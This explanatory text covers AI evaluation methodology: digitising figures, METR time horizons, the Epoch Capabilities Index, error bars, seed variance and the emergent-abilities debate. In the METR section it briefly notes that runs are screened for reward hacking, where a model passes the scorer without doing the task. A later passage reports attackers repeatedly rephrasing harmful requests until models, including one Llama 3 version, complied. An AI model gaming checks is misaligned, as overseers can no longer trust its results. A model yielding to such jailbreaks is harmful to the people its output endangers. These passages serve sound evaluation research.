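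The reader can follow the steps above for a vector figure, but the axes need some extra care. Two known positions are enough to set an axis's scale, but the reader needs a third to test it. Tick marks and grid lines are safer reference points than the middle of a text label, and a label on a calculated result may be rounded.

Conversion to SVG can also rearrange the file. Jones thought the Epoch AI team had been lucky to get a version easy to process. The original PDF gives each dot's position relative to the previous dot, so missing one would shift all the dots after it. Drawing the recovered points over the original figure should expose such mistakes.

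It also helps to reproduce a published result from the recovered points, as Czech and colleagues did for Llama 3 when they matched Meta's exponent.

A bitmap, such as a PNG, JPEG or screenshot, stores only the colour of each pixel. The reader marks two known values on each axis, finds the centre of each dot, and converts pixel positions into values. If a logarithmic axis covers a thousandfold range in 600 pixels, moving one pixel changes the value by about 1.2%. Reading every dot twice gives a rough idea of the error. JPEG compression blurs colours, so a loss value read from a dot's colour would be much less reliable than one recovered from the Chinchilla figure.

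The best place to start with an interactive chart is its download button. If there isn't one, the browser's developer tools often show the data file the page loads, with more digits than appear on screen. The labels that pop up over each dot are a fallback, but they are usually rounded. Publishers update these charts, so it helps to save a dated copy.

Even a perfect extraction recovers only what the authors plotted. DeepMind trained more than 400 models, but the figure has 245 dots. When Besiroglu and colleagues tested whether the constants differed, they treated those dots as a fair sample of all the runs, which outsiders can't check.

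Dots can also overlap. A vector file usually still lists each one separately, but a bitmap loses the ones underneath. Hoffmann and colleagues also smoothed their training losses before taking the final values, so the recovered losses don't show the original noise.

Readers also can't tell from the dots why a fit went wrong. The audit established that the constants didn't match the data, but the cause became clear only when Borgeaud replied that the fit had used an average instead of a sum.

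## How task results become a point on a capability plot

Each dot on the best-known plots of AI capability comes from a fit to hundreds of test results, whereas each dot in the Chinchilla figure stood for one training run. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) both use an S-shaped curve that relates a model's ability to the difficulty of what it attempts. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people need to complete it, while Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores.

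### From attempts to success rates

Kwa and colleagues based the first version of the time horizon on 170 tasks. METR's current suite, version 1.1, has 228: 66 very short software tasks, 157 longer ones from the HCAST collection, and 5 machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. Nguyen and Fithian describe a task as written instructions (for example, to implement a function or train a classifier), a place to submit the solution, and a program that marks it as pass or fail.

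This stage also involves some human judgement. METR searches the runs for reward hacking, in which a model passes the scoring program without doing the task. Human reviewers examine the suspicious runs and rescore some of them. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish.

A model typically attempts each task six to eight times. If it passes four attempts out of six, its success rate on that task is 67%. But Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were unanimous, either all passes or all fails. If attempts were independent, with the success rates that the standard curve predicts, only about 60% would be unanimous. Six attempts at one task therefore give much less information about a model than single attempts at six different tasks. METR collects more than a thousand results per model, but the precision of a horizon depends mainly on the number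 of tasks, which is 228.

### From human attempts to task lengths

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For times of 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary mean is 2 hours 20 minutes. In a note METR published on the measure's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors estimates that ordinary means would make the average times about 25% longer.

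METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead. These estimates are most common among the long tasks. When METR introduced version 1.1, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more.

The times are also noisy. According to METR's analysis, 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. A task listed at 6 hours could easily have a true length of 2 hours.

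In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through to the horizons, which widened their confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR had left out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Counting those failures as evidence that a task is long raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so these problems affect the height of the dots much more than the slope of the trend.

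METR thinks its task lengths are probably longer than a regular employee would need, since contractors start without any knowledge of the project. A 2-hour task is closer to 2 hours of work for a new hire. A time horizon also doesn't show how long an AI can work by itself, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Fitting the curve and reading off the horizon

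Each AI model now has a list of 228 task lengths with a success rate beside each one. METR fits this formula to the list:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time t. The fitting software estimates two constants for each model, h and β. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ gives 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply predicted success falls as tasks get longer.

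The horizon for any other success rate can be calculated from the same two constants, h and β. The formula is equivalent to p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β, where the left side is the odds of success. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours, and METR's published results imply a β of about 0.6. The 80% horizon is therefore 12 hours divided by 4^(1/0.6), which is about 10.1, giving about 1 hour 11 minutes. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how reliably they complete shorter tasks.

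The software fits h and β by maximum likelihood. For each attempt, it calculates the negative logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to the actual result, the same measure used as the loss in training. It then finds the curve with the smallest weighted total. The weights keep large families of similar tasks from dominating the fit. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks has the same total weight as four tasks that are each alone in their family.

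A model's 80% horizon is not independent of its 50% horizon, because both are read from the same fitted curve. The METR author warns that the 80% horizon can fall when a model improves at long tasks it rarely solves, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. A more flexible curve would avoid this, but METR kept the simple one partly because it is easy to understand and partly because the analysis requires about 300,000 fits, mostly for the confidence intervals. A 99% horizon is unlikely to be available soon. The author estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly marked.

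### Why extra successes shortened a horizon

In March 2026, METR published a study of how much its horizon estimates depend on choices in the analysis. It focused on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and was therefore closest to the upper limit of the task suite. In one test, the analyst changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although this only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours.

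The curves behind these readings explain the odd result. The percentages below come from the formula, with β set to match METR's horizons (0.6 for the real record and 0.95 for the altered one).

| Task length | Predicted success, real record | Predicted success, altered record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
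| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that should be trivial for it. A failure on a one-minute task adds 6.0 to the total that the software minimises on the steeper curve, compared with 4.0 on the shallower one. A failure on a 12-hour task adds only about 0.6 or 0.7. A few failures on easy tasks therefore rule out the steeper curve.

The shallower curve still has to pass close to the results for tasks of a few hours, so it is lower on the left and higher on the right. It crosses 50% later because few tasks are long enough to constrain its right side, and none is longer than 30 hours. Without the careless mistakes, the best fit can be the steep curve, which crosses 50% at 9 hours. Only Opus 4.6's 50% point fell substantially in this test, probably because the other models' 50% points were further inside the range of task lengths.

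A mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 had a similar effect. The software had been penalizing large values of β, a technique known as regularization, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The mistake had tended to make the 50% horizons of weak models too low, and 80% horizons had generally been too low for all models. Copies of the chart from before that date plot the same test results at different heights.

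### Opus 4.6 under other reasonable analyses

METR also tried eleven other ways to turn the success rates into a curve. One caps the predicted chance of success at 99.5%, so that a failure on an easy task counts for less. Another is a moving average over tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave a shorter 50% horizon than the standard curve, and often a longer 80% horizon.

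METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and checking how well each curve predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models predicted them best. Estimating a separate slope for each model, as METR's standard method does, added more noise than information.

The table shows how other changes affect Opus 4.6. Several of the approximate values follow from percentage changes that METR published.

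| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Failures under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

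The third and fourth rows keep all the real results and change only the calculation. The correction for noisy lengths is the less certain of the two. Random errors tend to exaggerate the lengths of the longest tasks, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone overestimated its length. METR can't remove these errors, so it added more, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. For Opus 4.6 this cut the 50% horizon by 36%, but METR says it can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%. A cruder check, which counted every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

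The private-task result raises the question of whether Opus 4.6 was trained, deliberately or by accident, on the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. Anthropic told METR that it was not, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems, which account for almost all of the difference. On four of these problems, Opus 4.6 had success rates of 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%, compared with 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% for Opus 4.5, the previous model. The problems involve improving code or a model as far as possible, and Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at this. The successes look genuine, but nearly five hours of the 12-hour horizon depend on a handful of tasks.

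A model's horizon can change even more when METR revises the suite. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but it attributes most of the movement to the tasks and to chance differences between runs.

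The mix of subjects matters as well as the number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no successes on tasks between 2 and 4 hours long in the original suite, which had only six samples in that range, mostly from cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have held back on cybersecurity training for safety reasons, and that a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on such contests. The claim about Anthropic is speculation, but with so few samples, a change in one skill could move the fitted curve.

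METR concludes that the choice of tasks causes more uncertainty than the choice of curve. All the 50% horizons in the table still fall inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The dot therefore shows that Opus 4.6 is far ahead of a model with a 30-minute horizon, but not whether its own horizon is 7 hours or 12.

### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. If a model passed every attempt, the formula would have no best value for the horizon h, because a longer horizon would always fit slightly better.

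The upper end of the interval becomes unstable well before that. Some of METR's bootstrap samples contain few of the long tasks that the model failed, and the horizon fitted to such a sample can be enormous. Lee quotes METR's David Rein describing the Opus 4.6 measurement as "extremely noisy."

Adding longer tasks helps narrow the interval around a model's estimated horizon. Version 1.1 raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models could do almost all of it.

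METR's 16-hour warning accompanied the result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the chart. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, reported that the model had reached the upper edge of the range, succeeding at some tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours. A dot in that region is best read as a lower limit. If the next model were plotted at the same height, the chart couldn't show whether it was equally capable or far better.

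METR's November 2026 update includes some new tasks that would take people far longer than anything in the original suite and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

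These tasks raise the ceiling, but they also change what the vertical axis measures. A program can check whether a function works, but an expert has to judge an evaluation design. Timing people on very long tasks is expensive, so more of the task lengths are likely to be estimates. Nguyen and Fithian also caution that difficulty may not keep rising with human time as it has so far. If it levelled off among the longer tasks, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a small improvement in a model would produce a large jump in its horizon. The appendix by Kinniment and colleagues on difficulty estimation and human baselines is a good starting point for anyone using the new results.

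### What the human times add to an average score

Critics have objected that a time horizon is little more than an average score in more impressive units. Anyone who knows the share of tasks each model solved and the length of each task can nearly reproduce METR's trend.

The objection is right for the curve with a shared slope. Once the slope is set, the software chooses h so that, with the usual weights, the predicted number of successes equals the observed number. Two models with the same weighted average on the same tasks therefore get the same horizon, even if one solved mostly short tasks and the other mostly long ones. METR's standard curve gives each model its own slope, so the horizon also depends on which tasks the model solved, but that version predicted missing results less well.

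Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, based on the pattern of passes and fails as well as how long the task takes humans. They gave each AI an ability score on the same scale, then shifted and stretched the scores to fit METR's axis. The rescaled scores were almost identical to METR's time horizons, and visibly closer to them than the improved horizons that Nguyen and Fithian had calculated from the same fit. They suggest that METR may have been measuring general ability on the suite without intending to, and that such a measure is valuable but shouldn't be called a time horizon.

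The claim in the METR author's note is fairly modest and already allows for much of this. The note describes the horizon as a way to convert benchmark performance into an intuitive measure of ability, using human timings. The author has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and considers the long-run slope more important than any one model's figure.

This is a good defence of the conversion as long as human time predicts difficulty for AI. A horizon of 2 hours gives at least a rough idea of how hard the tasks were, which an average score of 60% doesn't. The prediction works well overall on METR's software tasks, but it can fail elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study that found only a weak link between human time and AI success in video understanding, and a 2026 study that found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. Even where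 METR could calculate horizons for other kinds of work, they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. The horizons on the famous chart therefore apply to software tasks like METR's, and readers can't assume they hold for office work in general.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The ECI combines many benchmarks without timing any people. It uses item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. In the ECI, AI models take the place of students and whole benchmarks take the place of questions:

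expected score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's discrimination, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. METR's formula has the same form, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures or estimates t separately, while Epoch AI has to infer D from the scores.

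No model has been run on every benchmark. Old models often lack results on new tests, and few people run new models on tests that became easy years ago. The method can still compare models that have no test in common. An invented example shows this with two benchmarks, both assumed for now to have a discrimination of 1.

| Model | Basic test | Expert test | Fitted ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 50% | – | 0 |
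| Birch | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| Cedar | – | 73% | 3 |

On the S-shaped curve, the step from 50% to 73% corresponds to 1 unit of ability, so the basic test puts Birch 1 unit above Ash. The step from 27% to 73% corresponds to 2 units, so the expert test puts Cedar 2 units above Birch. Cedar is therefore 3 units above Ash. The formula also predicts the two unmeasured scores in the table: 95% for Cedar on the basic test and 12% for Ash on the expert test. A reader who doubted the index could run Cedar on the basic test and compare its score with the prediction.

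This comparison depends on Birch, the only model that was run on both tests. If Birch's developer had trained it heavily on material like the basic test, its score on that test would overstate its general ability, and the estimated gap between Ash and Cedar would be wrong. With many models and benchmarks, software adjusts all the constants at once to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, so one unusual score distorts the estimates less.

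Discrimination makes the problem harder. If the expert test had a discrimination of 2, the step from 27% to 73% would be only 1 unit of ability, and Cedar's ability would be 2 instead of 3. The scores in the table fit both discrimination values perfectly, so an analyst needs more models that took both tests to choose between them. If two such models are 1 unit apart on the basic test and twice as far apart on the expert test's curve, the expert test must have twice the discrimination.

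### Why the index has no natural units

The formula depends only on a(C − D), so the predicted scores stay the same if we add 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if we double every ability and difficulty and halve every discrimination. The analyst therefore has to choose the scale's zero point and unit, because the data can't determine them.

Epoch AI makes the choice by fixing two models at 130 and 150. If Ash were fixed at 130 and Cedar at 150, Birch would be a third of the way between them, at 136.7. With the other value for the expert test's discrimination, Birch would be halfway, at 140.

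Zero on the ECI doesn't mean no ability, so percentage growth in the index isn't meaningful. A score of 150 is not 15% better than a score of 130, just as 30 °C is not twice as hot as 15 °C. Differences in points are more meaningful because, if the formula describes the benchmark scores well, equal differences correspond to the same change in the odds of success on a given benchmark.

Nguyen and Fithian see this as a trade-off of combining many benchmarks. METR ties its scale to human time, which makes it easier to interpret but limits it to tasks that people have timed or whose duration experts can estimate. The ECI can use any benchmark with enough scores, but it gives each model only one ability value. A model excellent at mathematics and poor at reading images may therefore get the same index as one moderately good at both.

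### What changes when benchmarks are added

The ECI also needs newer, harder tests as the strongest models approach full marks on the existing ones, because near the top of the curve a tiny change in score corresponds to a large change in ability. With a discrimination of 1, going from 50% to 51% takes a 0.04-unit increase in ability, but going from 98% to 99% takes 0.7 units, more than 17 times as much. A few wrongly marked questions could easily account for the one-point gain from 98% to 99%.

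A new benchmark can change scores already on the chart, because the software estimates all the constants together. Suppose an analyst adds a third test, also with a discrimination of 1, on which Birch scores 50% and Cedar 73%. This test puts Cedar 1 unit above Birch, while the expert test puts it 2 units above. The best compromise is a gap of about 1.5, which puts Cedar 2.5 units above Ash. With Ash and Cedar still fixed at 130 and 150, Birch moves from 136.7 to about 138.

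Adding the new test also changes the plotted positions of models that never took it. A fourth model, Dogwood, which took only the basic test and scored 62%, would rise from 133.3 to about 134 without being retested, because the estimated distance between the two fixed models has changed.

The choice of new tests also affects what the index measures. If most of them involve programming, models that are good at programming will tend to rise relative to the others. A later version of the index may well be a better estimate, since it draws on more scores. But a difference between a number in an old article and one on the current chart may come from a change in the benchmarks, so comparisons should use numbers from the same version.

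## What averages, selected models and error bars leave out

Every score behind an index or a time horizon could have been different if the benchmark had contained other questions, if the model had answered the same questions differently, or if training again from the same recipe had produced a slightly different model. Most plots don't show this variation, and an error bar usually covers only part of it.

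### The luck of the questions

Suppose a model answers 24 of 30 questions correctly, a score of 80%. The usual formula for the standard error of a score p on n questions is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/30) = 0.073

or 7.3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, about ±14 points, so it runs from 66% to 94%. With 500 questions the same score would have an interval of ±3.5 points, and with 14,000 questions ±0.7. A reader who knows the number of questions can therefore add a rough error bar to any plot that lacks one.

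Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that this interval assumes the questions are a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. It estimates how far the score might be from the model's average over the whole pool. A test needs many questions to detect a small difference between models. In one of Miller's examples, with plausible but invented inputs, it needs about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points.

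The formula becomes unreliable on small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of evaluations with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives an error of zero, even though the model could still miss other questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that avoids this problem. The Wilson interval is 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20, and 63% to 90% for 24 out of 30.

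Error bars can be too small when they treat related questions as independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several of its questions. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Qiu (2026) measured the effect in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using a small mathematics model and a benchmark that generates many versions of each school problem from a template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score (its typical distance from the mean) was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when each draw had ten versions of each of ten templates. The usual interval was equally wide in both cases, so in the second it contained the right score only about half the time.

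Resampling whole templates raised that share to 85%. It still fell short because ten templates give little information about how much templates differ. In an extreme case, Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from a single code repository, and an interval made by resampling repositories never contained the target score because there was only one repository to resample.

Models also give different answers to the same question on different attempts. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on exams of 30 and 40 questions. The top of that range is probably the gap between high and low runs rather than a standard deviation, because independent right-or-wrong answers to 30 questions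 can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Even so, one run on such a short test is a poor basis for ranking models.

Averaging many attempts at each question removes the noise from randomness in a model's answers, but not the noise from which questions the benchmark happens to include. Miller calculates that if difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, unlimited attempts would remove two thirds of the variance. The standard error would still be 58% of its value with one attempt per question.

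Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than their separate error bars suggest, because an easy set of questions raises both scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the scores are treated as unrelated. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many attempts as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Overlapping error bars therefore don't show that two models are equally good. Readers need an error bar for the difference itself, which few plots include.

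### Training the same model twice

Training starts from random parameters and usually processes text in a random order. Changing either produces a different model, but companies rarely repeat an expensive training run to see how much the scores would change.

For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting parameters. The table compares the variation between these models with the usual error from question sampling. The third column shows the standard deviation multiplied by 1.96 so the two can be compared directly.

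| Benchmark | Standard deviation between runs | 95% range between runs | 95% interval from question sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (10,042 questions) | 0.21 | ±0.4 | ±0.9 |
| COPA (100) | 2.15 | ±4.2 | ±8.3 |
| HumanEval (164) | 1.11 | ±2.2 | ±4.0 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 0.41 | ±0.8 | ±0.9 |
| TriviaQA (11,313) | 0.45 | ±0.9 | ±0.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (6,511) | 0.87 | ±1.7 | ±1.1 |

In Madaan and colleagues' data, variation between training runs is about as large as sampling error on GSM8K and TriviaQA, and larger on BIG-Bench Hard, when both are measured as one standard deviation. They conclude that variation between runs is generally well below the 95% interval, but they compare one standard deviation of that variation with an interval that extends almost two standard deviations either side of the score. Adding questions reduces only the sampling error, so on a very large benchmark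 most of the remaining uncertainty can come from training.

Other studies disagree about how much the seed matters. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent across runs, except for two runs of the largest model in which the loss had spiked during training. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that benchmark scores varied greatly across eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even with the data order fixed.

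Small effects are especially easy to misread from a single seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training first on artificial text improves a model with 3 billion parameters. On a grammar benchmark, the measured effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across three seeds, so a study with only one of them could have reported either harm or benefit.

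A standard deviation can also mislead when the runs don't cluster around their mean. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that had learned to handle longer numbers and another that mostly failed.

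When some runs succeed and others fail, the mean score may describe neither group. If 70 of 100 runs at one model size score 95% and the other 30 score 5%, the mean is 68%, a score that no run got. As models grow, the share of successful runs can rise gradually, even though each run still either succeeds or fails. A plot with one run per size may then show a sudden jump at a size that depends partly on luck.

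Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced the last layers of each with random values, and trained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to give a valid answer, while the rest scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. A model three times larger did not show this split on that mixture. The copies' training losses formed one smooth cluster, so a loss plot would not have shown the two groups.

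These were toy models and partly retrained ones, because nobody can afford 80 full training runs of a large model. The results don't establish how often the skills of leading models split this way. Readers can ask how many training runs each dot represents and, if a study has several, to see each run plotted as its own dot.

### How exponential curves average to a power law

Averaging over problems can change the mathematical form of a trend. When a model attempts each problem many times and any correct attempt counts as success, the average failure rate often falls as a power law in the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this is odd, because the failure rate on any individual problem does not follow a power law.

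If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. That is exponential decay, which is much faster than a power law. The average depends on how p varies between problems. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

which is close to 1/k, a power law with exponent −1.

| Attempts (k) | Failure rate, problem with p = 0.5 | Failure rate, problem with p = 0.01 | Average failure rate, p spread evenly |
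|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90% | 9.1% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 37% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.004% | 0.1% |

The hardest problems produce the slow decline in the average failure rate. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved any problem whose chance of success per attempt, p, is well above 1/k, so the remaining failures come mostly from problems with p below about 1/k. If the share of problems with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b, the average failure rate falls in proportion to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law if and only if the distribution of very hard problems has this shape.

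They checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that attackers had put to models repeatedly in different forms. With repeated attempts, the failure rate on each individual problem or request fell exponentially, while most of the average failure rates followed power laws. The exception was a version of Llama 3, which attackers got to comply with every request within the allowed number of attempts. There was no group of very resistant requests to slow the fall in the average, so the attackers' average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

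The straight part of the plot doesn't show how the average failure rate will change with many more attempts. A benchmark has a limited number of problems, so if the model can solve all of them, the average must eventually fall exponentially, once the hardest problem accounts for nearly all the remaining failures. If 5% are impossible for the model, the average levels off at 5%. A histogram of single-attempt success rates is more informative. In tests on artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues used such distributions to estimate the exponent with about a tenth of the usual error.

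Averaging can hide sudden changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits a model's smooth loss curve into curves for groups of similar examples. The loss for some groups dropped abruptly, but at different times, so the average declined steadily.

### Scoring rules and the dispute over sudden abilities

Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right independently, with the same accuracy. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all five digits are right, so the expected score is the per-digit accuracy raised to the fifth power.

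| Accuracy per digit | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Suppose a model answers problems with five-digit answers, and its errors on each digit are independent. Raising its per-digit accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the exact-match score by 14 points, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds another 42. The average number of wrong digits falls by 1 each time. The same answers can therefore produce a sharp upward bend when scored by exact match, or a straight line when scored by the number of wrong digits.

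This arithmetic is central to a long dispute about emergent abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples, many of them plots in which scores stay near random guessing over a wide range of training compute and then rise sharply. If such jumps are real, forecasts from small models could miss important new abilities, including dangerous ones.

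In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the scoring rules had created the jumps. They rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by edit distance, roughly the number of changes needed to correct an answer, and the sudden jump became a steady improvement. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing rules, exact match and picking the right option in a multiple-choice question.

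Small tests can exaggerate the jump because a model with low accuracy may score zero. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, every model in the family scored above chance.

Uneven gaps between model sizes can also make an improvement look sudden. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites accuracy of 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. The second model is about twice the size of the first, but the third is 13 times the size of the second. If each digit were answered independently, those scores would correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. That improvement is still large, but not obviously sudden.

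Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They showed that loss on six of the tasks improved while the scores stayed near random. But they called scoring without partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", since they also saw jumps on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right. They also couldn't use the smooth loss curves to predict when the scores would jump.

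Later replies questioned the smoother measures. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance correlated poorly with exact match on a word-unscrambling task. Forecasts of edit distance would therefore be very noisy predictors of correct answers, which people usually care about more.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots scores against training loss instead of model size. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two sets of mathematics problems, models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. On the two exams, the probability models gave the correct option showed the same threshold, so all-or-nothing scoring wasn't the cause. The value 2.2 applies only to this training text and this way of splitting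 it into tokens.

One continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options, and lower is better. Du and colleagues warned that a lower Brier score doesn't always mean better performance on the task. For example, a model that puts 100% on one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5. Putting 25% on each option instead halves the score to 0.75, although the probabilities still contain no information about which answer is right. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to show that jumps disappear on multiple-choice tasks, so this problem weakens their multiple-choice evidence more than their arithmetic evidence.

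Even under a continuous measure, results can jump partly because of the answer format. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model, its results on the standard format of MMLU, where the model answers with a letter from A to D, rose suddenly after about 800 billion tokens under both accuracy and a continuous measure. Their smaller models scored no better than chance in that format but well above chance when they chose between the full texts of the answers. The jump may therefore partly reflect learning to answer with letters.

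Zhao and colleagues add that a jump can be real for one training run while the chance of success rises smoothly across runs. In their results, runs also split into successes and failures under continuous measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that scoring rules explain some reported jumps but not all, and that researchers still can't say which jumps reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms.

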